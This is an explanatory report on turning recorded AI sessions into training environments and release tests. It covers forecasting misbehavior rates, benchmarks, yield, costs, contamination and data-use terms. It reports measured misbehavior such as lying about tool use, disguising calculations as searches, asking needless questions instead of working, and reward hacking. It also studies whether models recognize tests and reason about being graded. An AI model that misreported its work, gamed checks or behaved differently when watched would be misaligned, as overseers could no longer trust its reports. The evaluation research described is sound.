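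Measuring the damage directly takes too many runs for routine use, since Shen and colleagues needed an average of 331 continuations for each failed run. It also requires restoring the machine exactly, which worked for 74% of the runs they tried. *ProbeAgent* (2026) tests a diagnosis with less work by building a new task in which the same failure should happen again. In one example, an agent calculates a total but stops without saving the report the user requested. Because the suspected weakness is stopping before delivering the file, the new task might involve a database or a spreadsheet instead, but still require saving a file. The system validates the task, which comes with its own checker and reference solution, then gives it to the same agent. If the agent saves the file without trouble, the developer has reason to doubt the diagnosis before any training begins.

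## How do records of real use become tests for the next model?

Before releasing a new model, developers can use old sessions to help predict how it will behave with real users. They can remove the old model's latest reply from a stored conversation and have the new model write its own, or put an agent back at the start of a recorded task and have it do all the work again.

Regenerating a reply takes little preparation because the conversation supplies most of what the model needs, so a developer can test hundreds of thousands of conversations. The results show how often the model does something wrong, such as claiming to have checked a booking that it never looked up. They don't show whether an agent would finish the job. Testing that means repeating the whole task, and each task needs files, tools and a grader, so these tests cover far fewer cases. SWE-Together, for example, has 109 tasks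 from public coding sessions.

### Regenerating the next reply

In June 2026, OpenAI announced Deployment Simulation, a method for forecasting how often a new model will misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. **Sample.** The software picks users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the rest.
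2. **Regenerate.** The candidate model writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the product.
3. **Look for new problems.** An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
4. **Forecast.** A grader model, with a fixed prompt for each kind of misbehavior, labels the replies. The share it flags becomes the forecast.
5. **Check.** After release, the same graders label replies from real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

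Suppose a customer asks an airline's chatbot whether it has cancelled the old booking, and the current model says yes without checking. The next model gets the same conversation, ending with the customer's question. If it claims to have checked when it hasn't, the grader counts a lie about tool use. The test ends with that reply, so nobody has to simulate the customer.

Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 of them came from the second and third weeks after GPT-5.4's release. All the conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample leaves out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so the forecasts describe ordinary chats better than agents' work.

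### How accurate were the forecasts?

The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior, from disallowed sexual content to invented facts. For nine of these, they could compare the simulation with Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test consisting of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave.

Tracking these nine over three releases gives 27 cases, and in 13 of them the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of those 13 (92%), while the baseline, Challenging Prompts, did so in 7 (54%). Three of the baseline's six misses concerned extremist content, where it predicted no change because no model failed any of the challenging prompts. Across all 27 cases the gap was narrower, with 20 correct predictions for the simulation and 16 for the baseline. A developer doesn't know before release which rates will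 change a lot, so any single forecast is less reliable than 92% suggests.

Forecasting the rate itself is harder. The median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If the real rate is 10 in 100,000, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or about 7. Some forecasts for GPT-5.4 were much further off:

| Misbehavior, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
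|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking needless questions instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools three times as often as GPT-5.2. But it also predicted that invented facts would fall by half, and they rose. Overall, it was about as accurate as assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2. The simulation came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less.

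Calculator hacking means using the browser tool to do arithmetic while presenting it as a search. The forecast for it was 21 times too low. To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own conversations. The users and the model were then the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the test setup. The setup explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect setup, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was running the model through different software from the product's, and it has since corrected this.

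Williams and colleagues registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. They improved the simulation afterward and registered new forecasts in April, before looking at the real rates. The published forecasts were blind, but nobody had them when OpenAI decided to release the model. The researchers later found two errors in the figures they were comparing against, and correcting them made their method look less impressive.

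OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. New kinds of misbehavior have to be more common, because the researchers assume that the audit needs about ten examples to detect one. With 700,000 replies, this means a rate of about 1 in 35,000. In a retrospective test, the audit found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behavior. OpenAI still uses deliberately hostile tests to look for rare and severe failures.

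### Does the model recognize the test?

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would with a real user. Conversations from real use contain few clues that they are tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to say whether a conversation was real or a test, it labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. For traditional tests, including the coding benchmark SWE-bench, the share was 99–100%.

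The tests often contained obvious clues, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called `solution.py`. The few real conversations that GPT-5.2 wrongly classified as tests mostly came from people trying out the model or getting help with schoolwork.

The researchers also examined the model's written reasoning, because a model that can recognize a test may not mention it in its reasoning while working. GPT-5.2 reasoned about how others might oversee or grade it in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of simulated ones. The rate was 29% in SWE-bench tasks and 76% in tests for reward hacking.

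### Extending the method to agents

An agent's next turn can include hundreds of tool calls. If an unreleased model made those calls on live systems, it could cause the harm the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools, as in the simulators described earlier.

They used about 120,000 Codex sessions from OpenAI employees who had worked with GPT-5.4, and had GPT-5.5 redo the final turn of each. The simulating model could consult four things:

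- the original session, so that an identical tool call gets an identical result
- the code as it stood at the time, including files outside version control, in a container where it could run commands
- a database of tool calls and replies from other sessions
- read-only versions of network services

To test how realistic the simulation was, the researchers showed a judge model a real and a simulated version of the same turn and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the simulation had none of the four aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, which is close to guessing. When GPT-5.4 redid its own sessions in the simulation, it misbehaved at rates close to those in the real sessions.

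The researchers had unusually good conditions because they chose sessions for which OpenAI had saved the complete state of the code. The original session also helps less when the new model acts differently from the old one. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but Williams and colleagues don't compare this prediction with GPT-5.5's behavior after release.

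### Can public conversations replace private ones?

Researchers outside a company can't usually see its users' conversations, so OpenAI repeated the chat experiment with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users shared these conversations in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI sampled 100,000 of them and had newer models write the final reply in each.

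For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's recent private data. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five models and called the predictions surprisingly accurate. That description is fair for separating common problems from rare ones, since the rates ranged over four orders of magnitude. But 95% of the predictions were off by anything up to a factor of about 11 in either direction, which is too imprecise to judge a modest change from one model to the next.

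WildChat also contains little information about agents. For the six categories closest to agents' work, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task, errors were about 37 times larger than for the others. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

A public collection of conversations lets researchers compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four laboratories and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's automated safety test, and the two rankings of those models were almost identical. The researchers warn that an OpenAI judge may favor OpenAI's models, and that both tests may mostly measure ordinary faults like overconfidence rather than dangerous ones.

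### Running the whole task again

Cursor builds CursorBench, its main test of whole tasks, from its own engineers' sessions. According to the article *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026), Cursor uses a tool to trace finished code back to the request that led to it. The request becomes the task, and the engineer's finished change becomes a reference answer, which rebuilt sessions often lack.

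During a test, the software restores the code, gives the agent the opening request and runs it in the same harness that customers use. A model grades the result and can accept different correct solutions. Unlike SWE-Together, Cursor's main benchmark doesn't depend on a simulated user. Cursor separately tests how its models handle interruptions and feedback.

The tasks are larger than those in public benchmarks, but the requests are shorter. The median reference solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7–10 in two versions of SWE-bench. The median request is 390 characters long, while the public benchmarks' medians range from 1,185 to 3,055.

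In one task from Cursor's Composer 2 report, an engineer complains that a program reports failure after three attempts even though two succeeded, and asks the agent to check the logs. The logs contain unrelated warnings. The real cause is a bug in a separate tool that converts the code before it runs, and this bug carries an old error over into later attempts. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, an article about Cursor's testing, describes another task that consists of an error report and the word "fix." In a third task, the user blames the wrong part of the program, and the agent has to notice the mistake.

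Cursor's engineers are professional programmers who build a coding agent and know how to direct it, so they aren't typical of everyone who uses one. The shop owner with the faulty sales report would probably describe the problem differently, and might not notice if the agent fixed it badly. Many of the tasks also come from one company's code, so a model may do well partly because it suits that code or Cursor's harness.

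Cursor has compared CursorBench rankings with measurements from live use to show that they agree, and it runs the benchmark before each live update of Composer. But outsiders can't inspect the private tasks. Cursor also has an interest in the results, since Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, acquired the company. The rankings show no obvious favoritism. In the table from early December 2026, the best Grok model scored 48.6%, while the leader, Gemini 4 Neon, scored 65.4%.

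### Keeping training and test material apart

A high score can also mean that the model saw the test material in training. When Claude Fable 5 set a CursorBench record of 72.9%, Cursor's team suspected cheating. They read its traces on the hardest tasks and concluded that it had solved them legitimately. Reading traces can reveal that a model looked up an answer, but is less likely to reveal that it had seen the code in training.

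Cursor's Composer 2 report says that taking tasks from its engineers' sessions means "completely avoiding train-set contamination." A few months later, the company accidentally included an earlier snapshot of its own code in the training data for Grok 4.5. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* acknowledges that this gave the model an advantage on CursorBench and leaves out the model's score on that benchmark. The company doesn't know how large the advantage was, and has removed the data from the training of future models.

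The model could benefit without seeing the test questions. If an engineer had already fixed a problem when the snapshot was taken, the code would contain the answer. Even if the problem was still unfixed, a model that knows how the code fits together can work more easily from a one-line bug report. Keeping tasks private protects them from models that train on the public internet, but not from the company's own training data.

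Once a session becomes a training environment, neither it nor anything else made from it can provide a clean test. Terminal-Universe, for example, can create several tasks from one trace, and those tasks all belong in the same set, either training or test. If a task combines two projects, both projects belong in the same set.

Assigning sessions at random isn't enough either. Suppose the shop owner opens five sessions about the same sales report. If four go into training and one into the test, the model trains on the file that it will later have to fix. A developer can avoid this by dividing the sessions in larger groups:

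| How to divide the sessions | What this prevents | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|
| By user | The model practices one person's recurring requests and then meets them in the test | A colleague's sessions on the same project |
| By repository | The model learns the code, or the solution, from another session | Copies of the project under another name, and code shared between projects |
| By date, with the test sessions last | The model trains on later work that contains the answer to an earlier task | Users and projects that appear both before and after the date |

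Combining all three is safest but leaves fewer sessions to work with. It can also make the test less realistic, because many customers will use the next model on the same projects they used the last one for. A developer could therefore keep one test of later sessions from familiar projects, to measure how well the model serves existing customers, and another of sessions from projects the model has never seen, to measure how well it serves new ones.

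Test material can also influence training indirectly. If a developer writes training tasks to correct failures on a test, the score may rise more than the model's general ability. The developer can reduce this problem by using different sessions for training and testing. For example, if several customers complain that the airline agent forgets to refund a fare difference, the developer could create training tasks from some of the complaints and keep the others to test whether the model has learned to handle real cases.

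Deployment Simulation's final check is a partial safeguard against leaks. The conversations used in the simulation come from people who let OpenAI improve its models with their data, so some could also end up in training. A candidate trained on them might behave unusually well in the simulation, but it would then misbehave more often after release than forecast, and the check could reveal the difference.

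### Comparing scores when the test changes

Cursor reportedly refreshes CursorBench every two to three months, to keep up with better models and changes in what people ask for. Version 3.0 covered editing, restructuring and fixing code. Later versions added planning, code review and following instructions, and version 4.0 added long tasks such as investigations and managing jobs.

A model can score very differently on different versions of the benchmark. Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% on version 3.1, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*, but Cursor lists it at 27.7% on version 4.0. A reader who saw only the two scores might think the model had become much worse.

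Even a small revision affects models differently. For version 4.1, Cursor modified the instruction-following problems and gave agents more time.

| Model and effort setting | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, Max | 57.8% | 58.1% | +0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, Max | 55.5% | 54.4% | −1.1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, High | 52.9% | 56.5% | +3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, Medium | 39.2% | 34.3% | −4.9 |

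Sonnet 5.5 at its highest setting scored higher than Gemini 4 Argon on version 4.0 but lower on 4.1. Cursor warns that small differences may be due to chance, so the reversal may not mean much. But some scores rose between versions and others fell, so adding or subtracting a fixed number can't convert one version's results into the other's.

The harness can change too. According to LLMReference's *CursorBench* (2026), a page that tracks the scores, Cursor attributes part of Claude Fable 5.2's result to improvements in the prompt and harness. Some of the model's lead over older models may therefore come from those improvements.

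The most reliable solution is to rerun the old model on the new version of the test with the same harness. Cursor does this for many models, although its 4.1 table doesn't include Composer 2.5. A developer can also keep a small set of tasks unchanged between versions. These tasks will eventually become too easy or leak into training, but until then they show how much of a change in score comes from the model.

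Real use also changes without a new model. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of the typical kind of misbehavior varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Updates to the system's instructions may explain part of this variation. A lower rate after a release could therefore reflect different user requests instead of a better model. Having both models reply to the same stored conversations removes that difference.

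## How many usable environments do recorded sessions yield, and at what cost?

Most recorded sessions never become environments or tests. In published work, the share that does (the yield) ranges from under 1% to over 20%, mainly because researchers disagree about what makes a session usable. Requiring the original files and a checkable result rules out nearly every session. Developers can keep far more if they let a model fill in what is missing, but then part of each environment is made up.

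### Two funnels

SWE-Together, Meta's benchmark of coding sessions with a simulated user, is at the strict end. It kept 109 of 11,260 public sessions.

| Source of the sessions | Sessions | Tasks | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataClaw, donated by volunteers | 2,228 | 29 | 1.30% |
| Hyperswitch, work on a payments system | 784 | 9 | 1.15% |
| Pi-staging, a group of 29 datasets | 2,397 | 23 | 0.96% |
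| SWE-chat, real users of several harnesses | 5,851 | 48 | 0.82% |
| Total | 11,260 | 109 | 0.97% |

The collections have similar rates, so one bad collection can't explain the low total. Wu, Zhao and colleagues required several messages from the user, a public repository, code written mainly by the agent, and a result that a grader could check on an isolated machine.

Some of these rules suit a public benchmark better than a company's own training. A session with a single user message can't test how an agent responds to feedback, but could still make a good training task. A company also has no reason to reject a private repository it has permission to use. SWE-Together's 1% therefore doesn't predict the yield from private logs.

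Terminal-Universe, which rebuilds workspaces from traces and has a model write the missing files, keeps much more. Its traces come from two kinds of public collection:

| Stage | Command-line traces | Software-engineering traces | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces collected | 159,552 | 200,041 | 359,593 |
| Workspaces rebuilt | 48,762 | 19,501 | 68,263 |
| Assessed, after removing duplicates and benchmark material | 38,294 | 1,900 | 40,194 |
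| Judged sufficient | 35,809 | 1,464 | 37,273 |
| Yield | 22.4% | 0.7% | 10.4% |

In the last check, 93% of the workspaces tested passed, but most traces had already dropped out. Many command-line traces consist of commands that print little of any file's contents, so replay can restore almost nothing.

The software-engineering yield is about as low as SWE-Together's, but for a different reason. These collections contain many attempts at the same tasks in the same projects, and Wu, Zhang and colleagues assessed only one workspace per repository. The 1,464 repositories that passed supported about 10,300 tasks, so counting tasks instead of repositories gives a yield of about 5%.

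### Yield against faithfulness

SWE-Together requires the original repository at the right commit and an observable outcome. Terminal-Universe requires only enough material, real or invented, for a capable agent to make a serious attempt. Suppose the shop owner's sales report is in a private repository, and the trace contains one complete program file and part of another. SWE-Together would exclude the session, but Terminal-Universe could keep it by inventing the sales data and the rest of the code.

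Completion more than doubled the number of workspaces that passed the sufficiency check. With the replayed files alone, only about 15,800 would have passed, or 4.4% of the original traces.

A stricter definition of a usable environment would also require a task with a solution that passes its tests. Qwen3.7-Max, the teacher model, attempted one new task in each of 35,116 command-line workspaces and passed the tests in 25,386 of them. Under this definition, the command-line yield falls from 22% to about 16%. Wu, Zhang and colleagues point out that one model wrote the tasks, solutions and tests, so its tests may miss its own errors.

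DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub, according to *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis. Producing that many tasks from recorded sessions would take about 2.5 million sessions at SWE-Together's yield, or about 240,000 at Terminal-Universe's overall yield.

For a release test, a hundred faithful tasks may be more useful than thousands of partly invented ones, because the developer wants to know how the model will do on real work. It is less clear whether the same holds for training, and neither project compared a small set of faithful environments with a large set of partly invented ones.

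### More environments, more tasks or more solutions?

A developer with a fixed budget can enlarge a training set by rebuilding more environments, writing more tasks for each one, or collecting more solutions to each task. Wu, Zhang and colleagues tested all three on Terminal-Bench 2.1. They started with 17,558 environments, each with one task and one solution from the teacher model, then doubled the data in each of the three ways and trained the same smaller model on each enlarged set.

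| Training set | Environments | Tasks per environment | Solutions per task | Score | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting set | 17,558 | 1 | 1 | 53.2% | 4.1 points |
| Twice the environments | 35,116 | 1 | 1 | 56.0% | 3.3 points |
| Twice the tasks | 17,558 | 2 | 1 | 53.8% | 3.3 points |
| Twice the solutions | 17,558 | 1 | 2 | 53.9% | 2.4 points |

The researchers conclude that new environments help most, because a second task in the same workspace mostly repeats what the model has already seen. This is plausible, but the gaps between scores are no larger than the spread between runs. Averaging six runs for each score reduces the uncertainty, but if the spread is a standard deviation, the 2.8-point gain from extra environments still has a standard error of about 2.1 points.

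The three options also differ in the resources they need. A second solution needs only another attempt by the teacher, while another 17,558 environments would need roughly 78,000 more command-line traces at the same yield, and more if many of them were duplicates.

Adding a different kind of task may be a more data-efficient way to increase variety. When the researchers added 3,500 solutions for tasks that span two projects to a set of 25,400 single-project solutions, the score rose from 56.4% to 58.4%. This gain is also within the spread, but it took far less additional data than doubling the environments.

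### What environments cost to buy

Barber and Denain's interviewees said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000. A few complex software tasks cost $20,000. Environments that imitate software cost more, since each one supports many tasks. Kourabi and Patel report that a copy of a website costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. A good copy of a product as complex as the messaging service Slack can cost about $300,000. An exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as one that lets the seller supply other laboratories.

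*SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, 许's report on a SemiAnalysis podcast recorded in July 2026, gives more recent figures. Labs were willing to pay more than $10,000 for a top coding task, which can take an engineer a whole day to design. That price is for the best tasks, so it doesn't show that ordinary ones have become more expensive. The labs' combined budgets for environment data this year were well over $10 billion.

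Buying as many tasks from contractors as Terminal-Universe has environments would cost between $7.5 million and $75 million, at $200 to $2,000 per task. This comparison overstates the trace method's cost advantage, because part of a contractor's price pays for quality control.

A cheap environment can also be a false economy if training on it is expensive. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimate the computing cost of one task over its lifetime:

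cost = tokens per attempt × price per token × attempts × training runs

Computing for one task costs $2,400, assuming five training runs, 64 attempts per run, 500,000 tokens per attempt and $15 per million tokens. Mechanize argues that saving a few hundred dollars on a task makes little sense if a poor task then wastes that $2,400. The company sells environments, so it benefits if laboratories accept this argument. The token price is the August 2025 price of the model Grok 4, and the 500,000 tokens per attempt is a forecast. Attempts at the time averaged about 100,000 tokens.

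The result depends heavily on solution length. Solutions in Terminal-Universe's main training set average about 44,000 tokens. At the same price and number of attempts, a task of that length would cost about $42 per training run, or $211 over five runs. Paying a contractor $2,000 for such a task would be hard to justify, and a cheaply rebuilt workspace would make more sense.

### Building environments without traces

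Developers can also have models build environments without any recorded sessions. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoForge*, start from nothing but descriptions of an agent's tools. For the airline agent, the process would run roughly like this:

1. A language model designs a database for reservations and flights, then writes working code for each tool.
2. The system links tools whose outputs can serve as inputs to others, and follows these links at random to produce sequences such as finding a customer, looking up a booking and changing it.
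3. A model combines sequences and adds reasoning steps, such as adding up several fares.
4. A model fills the database with invented records and writes a customer's request to fit the sequence.
5. The system runs the sequence and saves the final state of the database as the correct answer.

A new attempt gets a reward of 1 if it leaves the database in that state, and 0 otherwise. This means the developer doesn't have to work out whether an old session succeeded, which is one of the hardest parts of using traces. On τ²-Bench's airline tasks, the trained model scored 62.0%, compared with 58.0% for Qwen3-Thinking-30B-A3B, a model of the same size. On the telecom tasks, the scores were 76.3% and 26.3%. But the developer can't learn from this process what passengers actually ask for or how they phrase it.

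Other projects start from public code. According to Kourabi and Patel, SWE-rebench turned 450,000 proposed code changes into 21,336 tasks, a yield of 4.7%. In *Large-Scale Terminal Agentic Trajectory Generation from Dockerized Environments*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) began with 899,741 repositories. A scoring model selected 196,051 that looked complete, and about 17% of those produced a working environment. The researchers used the resulting 32,325 environments to generate just over a million tasks and obtained 50,733 solutions that passed their tests, about one for every 20 tasks. Public code therefore gives low yields too, but it is easier to replace than customer sessions, so a developer loses less by discarding it.

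Useful training does not require recorded sessions. *Cowork-Gym* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) generated 64,888 environments covering office work and programming, some from a list of desired skills and situations and others around existing documents or code. A simulated user can talk to the agent and edit the shared files, for example by replacing a table the agent has already analyzed. Training on this material raised three models' average scores on six benchmarks by 8.7, 6.4 and 4.1 points.

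It is harder to tell whether recorded sessions make better environments. The closest comparison in Terminal-Universe's results is with RST, a method that repeatedly extends existing tasks into longer ones. Both projects trained Qwen3.5-27B on sets of similar size (32,000 and 37,500 examples). The Terminal-Universe model scored 52.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and the RST model scored 49.4%. The RST score comes from that project's own report, and differences in the teacher model or the test settings could explain the gap.

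### The costs that remain when agents do the building

Having agents build environments removes the contractor's fee. A company that works from its own traces also avoids a vendor's profit margin and can keep its training priorities secret. It still has to pay for computing, much of it spent on material it will discard. Wu, Zhang and colleagues ran the completion agent on every rebuilt workspace, then removed about 10,500 of the command-line ones as duplicates or benchmark material. Removing these before running the agent would have been cheaper. About 9,700 of the teacher's attempts at single-workspace tasks also failed the tests, and each attempt could run for up to four hours.

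Checking takes even more computing. In Cowork-Gym, one agent builds the environment, another writes the grader in a separate sandbox, and a third runs the result and sends each fault back to the agent responsible. The third agent also tests whether the grader distinguishes between a correct result, an incomplete one, a malformed one and an untouched workspace. The cycle repeats until the environment passes or reaches a limit.

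Only 24,732 of 77,729 rollouts (31.8%) were good enough to train on. The filter removed rollouts with incomplete records, leaked private information, failed tasks or unsupported claims of success, so some of the loss reflects agents' mistakes rather than bad environments. A further selection step left 17,312 rollouts for supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning used only 2,873 environments. The others were not necessarily faulty, but a headline count of environments can greatly overstate how many a model is trained in through reinforcement learning.

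People are still needed to find out whether the agents' checks work. Barber and Denain's interviewees named quality control as the main bottleneck in producing environments at scale, and one said that preventing reward hacking takes many rounds of revision. A small inspection can't replace this work. The manual check of 30 Terminal-Universe workspaces found no leaked solutions, but a sample that small can't rule out leaks in almost 10% of all the workspaces.

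### What more traffic cannot supply

People only delegate tasks they think the agent can do and are willing to entrust to it, so even a company with many users can't expect its logs to cover everything eventually. A shop owner may ask for help with sales reports but never with a tax return, and more sales-report sessions won't produce a tax environment. Experts can write tasks that nobody has delegated. According to Kourabi and Patel, the experts who wrote tasks for GDPval, an OpenAI test with more than 1,000 tasks from 44 occupations, had an average of 14 years' experience.

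Tasks that the old model could barely begin are also likely to be missing. If the agent gives up after opening one file, replay can restore only that file. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that traces with more file changes and longer chains of tool calls led to more complex new rollouts, so the failures that a developer most wants to study may provide the least material for new environments. SWE-Together excludes sessions in which the person wrote most of the code, which probably also removes cases where the agent failed and the user took over. Contracts can forbid the use of further sessions in training.

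Users delegate some kinds of work much more than others. In Terminal-Universe's command-line workspaces, 84.7% of the projects are mainly in Python, and three fields (data processing, server operations and security) account for over 80%. Duplicates reduce the variety further. The 200,041 software-engineering traces yielded 1,900 repositories, or one for about every 105 traces. Customers' logs may be less repetitive than these collections, which often record several attempts at one task, but many customers will still ask for much the same thing.

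As a result, variety grows more slowly than volume. If requests of kind i make up a share pᵢ of sessions, the number of different kinds a developer can expect to see in n sessions is:

expected kinds = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

Suppose 90% of an airline agent's sessions are split equally among 20 common kinds of request, and the other 10% equally among 1,000 rare kinds.

| Sessions | Kinds of request seen |
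|---|---|
| 1,000 | 115 |
| 10,000 | 652 |
| 100,000 | 1,020 |

The first tenfold increase in traffic multiplies the number of kinds of request by almost six, but the next multiplies it by only 1.6. A low yield also reduces variety. If 1% of sessions become environments, 100,000 sessions produce 1,000 environments, which cover about 115 kinds of request, the same as in the first row. Most of those environments repeat the 20 common kinds.

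Some events are too rare to collect from recorded sessions. If an airport closure affects one session in 100,000, a developer with a 1% yield would need about ten million sessions to expect one environment with a closure. It is much easier to take an ordinary rebooking environment, cancel every flight from one airport in its database, and rewrite the grader to match.

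## Who may use the records, and how can they leak or be tampered with?

A company that stores a session doesn't automatically have the right to build a training environment from it. The major AI companies generally train on data from personal accounts unless the user opts out, and on data from business accounts only if the customer agrees. Even with permission, the company has to protect any private material in the environment and watch for people who try to influence the next model through the logs.

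### What the terms allow

The table compares four companies' terms in 2026. It is based mainly on Anthropic's *Data usage*, OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, GitHub's announcement of new rules for its Copilot coding assistant, and Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*.

| Company | Does it train on personal accounts? | How to opt out | How long it keeps personal sessions | Business accounts |
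|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, if the model improvement setting is on | Turn off the setting | Up to 5 years if the setting is on, 30 days if it is off | No training unless the customer opts in |
| OpenAI | Yes, by default | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | No training unless the customer opts in |
| GitHub Copilot | Yes, by default since April 24, 2026 | Opt out in the privacy settings | No period in the announcement | No training |
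| Cursor | Yes, if Privacy Mode is off | Turn on Privacy Mode | No period in the overview | Privacy Mode is on by default |

Anthropic asks new users to choose when they sign up. Existing users had until October 8, 2025 to choose, and after that they could not continue using Claude until they did, according to Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) describes the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out.

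Companies may still use some data from users who have opted out of training. If a ChatGPT user who has opted out rates a reply with a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Anthropic may also use feedback and conversations flagged for safety review. But when a Claude Code user shares a transcript after a satisfaction survey, Anthropic can't train on it and keeps it for at most six months.

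Permission to use a conversation may not cover the files behind it. OpenAI has a separate setting, "Include environments," for training on additional context from a user's Codex environments. Opting out in ChatGPT doesn't change this setting, so a user who wants to withhold everything has to check both. GitHub doesn't train on private repositories that are only stored ("at rest"), but it may train on private code that Copilot processes while someone is working, along with file names and repository structure.

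If a user deletes a chat, Anthropic won't use it in future training, but the data remains in training runs already in progress and in finished models. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* doesn't mention environments built from the chat. To respect the deletion fully, a developer would need to record which session each environment came from and delete any built from the deleted chat. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* exempts chats from its 30-day deletion period if the company has already de-identified them and separated them from the user's account.

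### Which sessions are missing?

These terms exclude much professional work, including the large private codebases and company databases that employees work on with agents. GitHub also excludes repositories owned by enterprises. According to the cloud company Tenki, GitHub also excludes members of paying organizations, and students and teachers who get Copilot Pro for free.

Employers can reduce the sample further. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* (2026) forbids staff to use personal Copilot plans with university code unless they turn off training and get written approval.

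AI companies keep no traces of some business sessions and need permission to train on others. OpenAI's *Admin Setup* says the company retains no data from Enterprise customers' use of Codex's command-line tool and editor extension. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes transcripts of business sessions, available through a compliance tool, that the company stores for six years by default but can't train on without the customer's express permission.

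A developer can give extra weight to work that appears too rarely in the records, but not to work that is missing. This may be one reason so much of the evidence in earlier sections comes from companies' own employees, including CursorBench, OpenAI's simulated Codex sessions and Alibaba's study of users' reactions. GitHub also began with Microsoft employees' data, and reports that using the data led programmers to accept more of Copilot's suggestions in several programming languages. Employees can supply real professional work, but their records won't show how an accountant or an airline's customers use an agent.

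If the airline in the earlier examples runs its support agent through OpenAI's API, OpenAI can't train on the sessions by default. The airline could build environments from them itself, if its promises to customers allow this. It could also opt in to sharing data with OpenAI, for the whole organization or for individual projects.

### Permission from the company behind the model

The user's consent may not be enough if another company's model wrote the agent's side of the trace. AI companies commonly forbid customers to train competing models on their models' outputs. *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* (Schneider, 2025) reports that Cursor added such a ban in June 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic have similar restrictions.

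Cursor's customers can choose models from several companies, so their traces can fall under several sets of terms. Suppliers can also withdraw their models. In August 2026, after SpaceX acquired Cursor, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to Cursor and proposed November 12 as the final date. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that the company couldn't be confident SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms of service.

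Rebuilding a session may reduce this problem, because the request and the original files usually come from the user. Terminal-Universe's replay stage, for example, leaves out the original agent's changes. But a developer would again be using another company's outputs if that company's model wrote the missing files, played the user or solved the tasks. Terminal-Universe used its own company's model, Qwen, for this work.

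### Why environments are harder to de-identify

A conversation often still makes sense after software removes names and numbers. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* describes separating sessions from users' IDs and filtering or obscuring sensitive data. OpenAI's replay tests could use de-identified ChatGPT conversations because the tests needed only the text.

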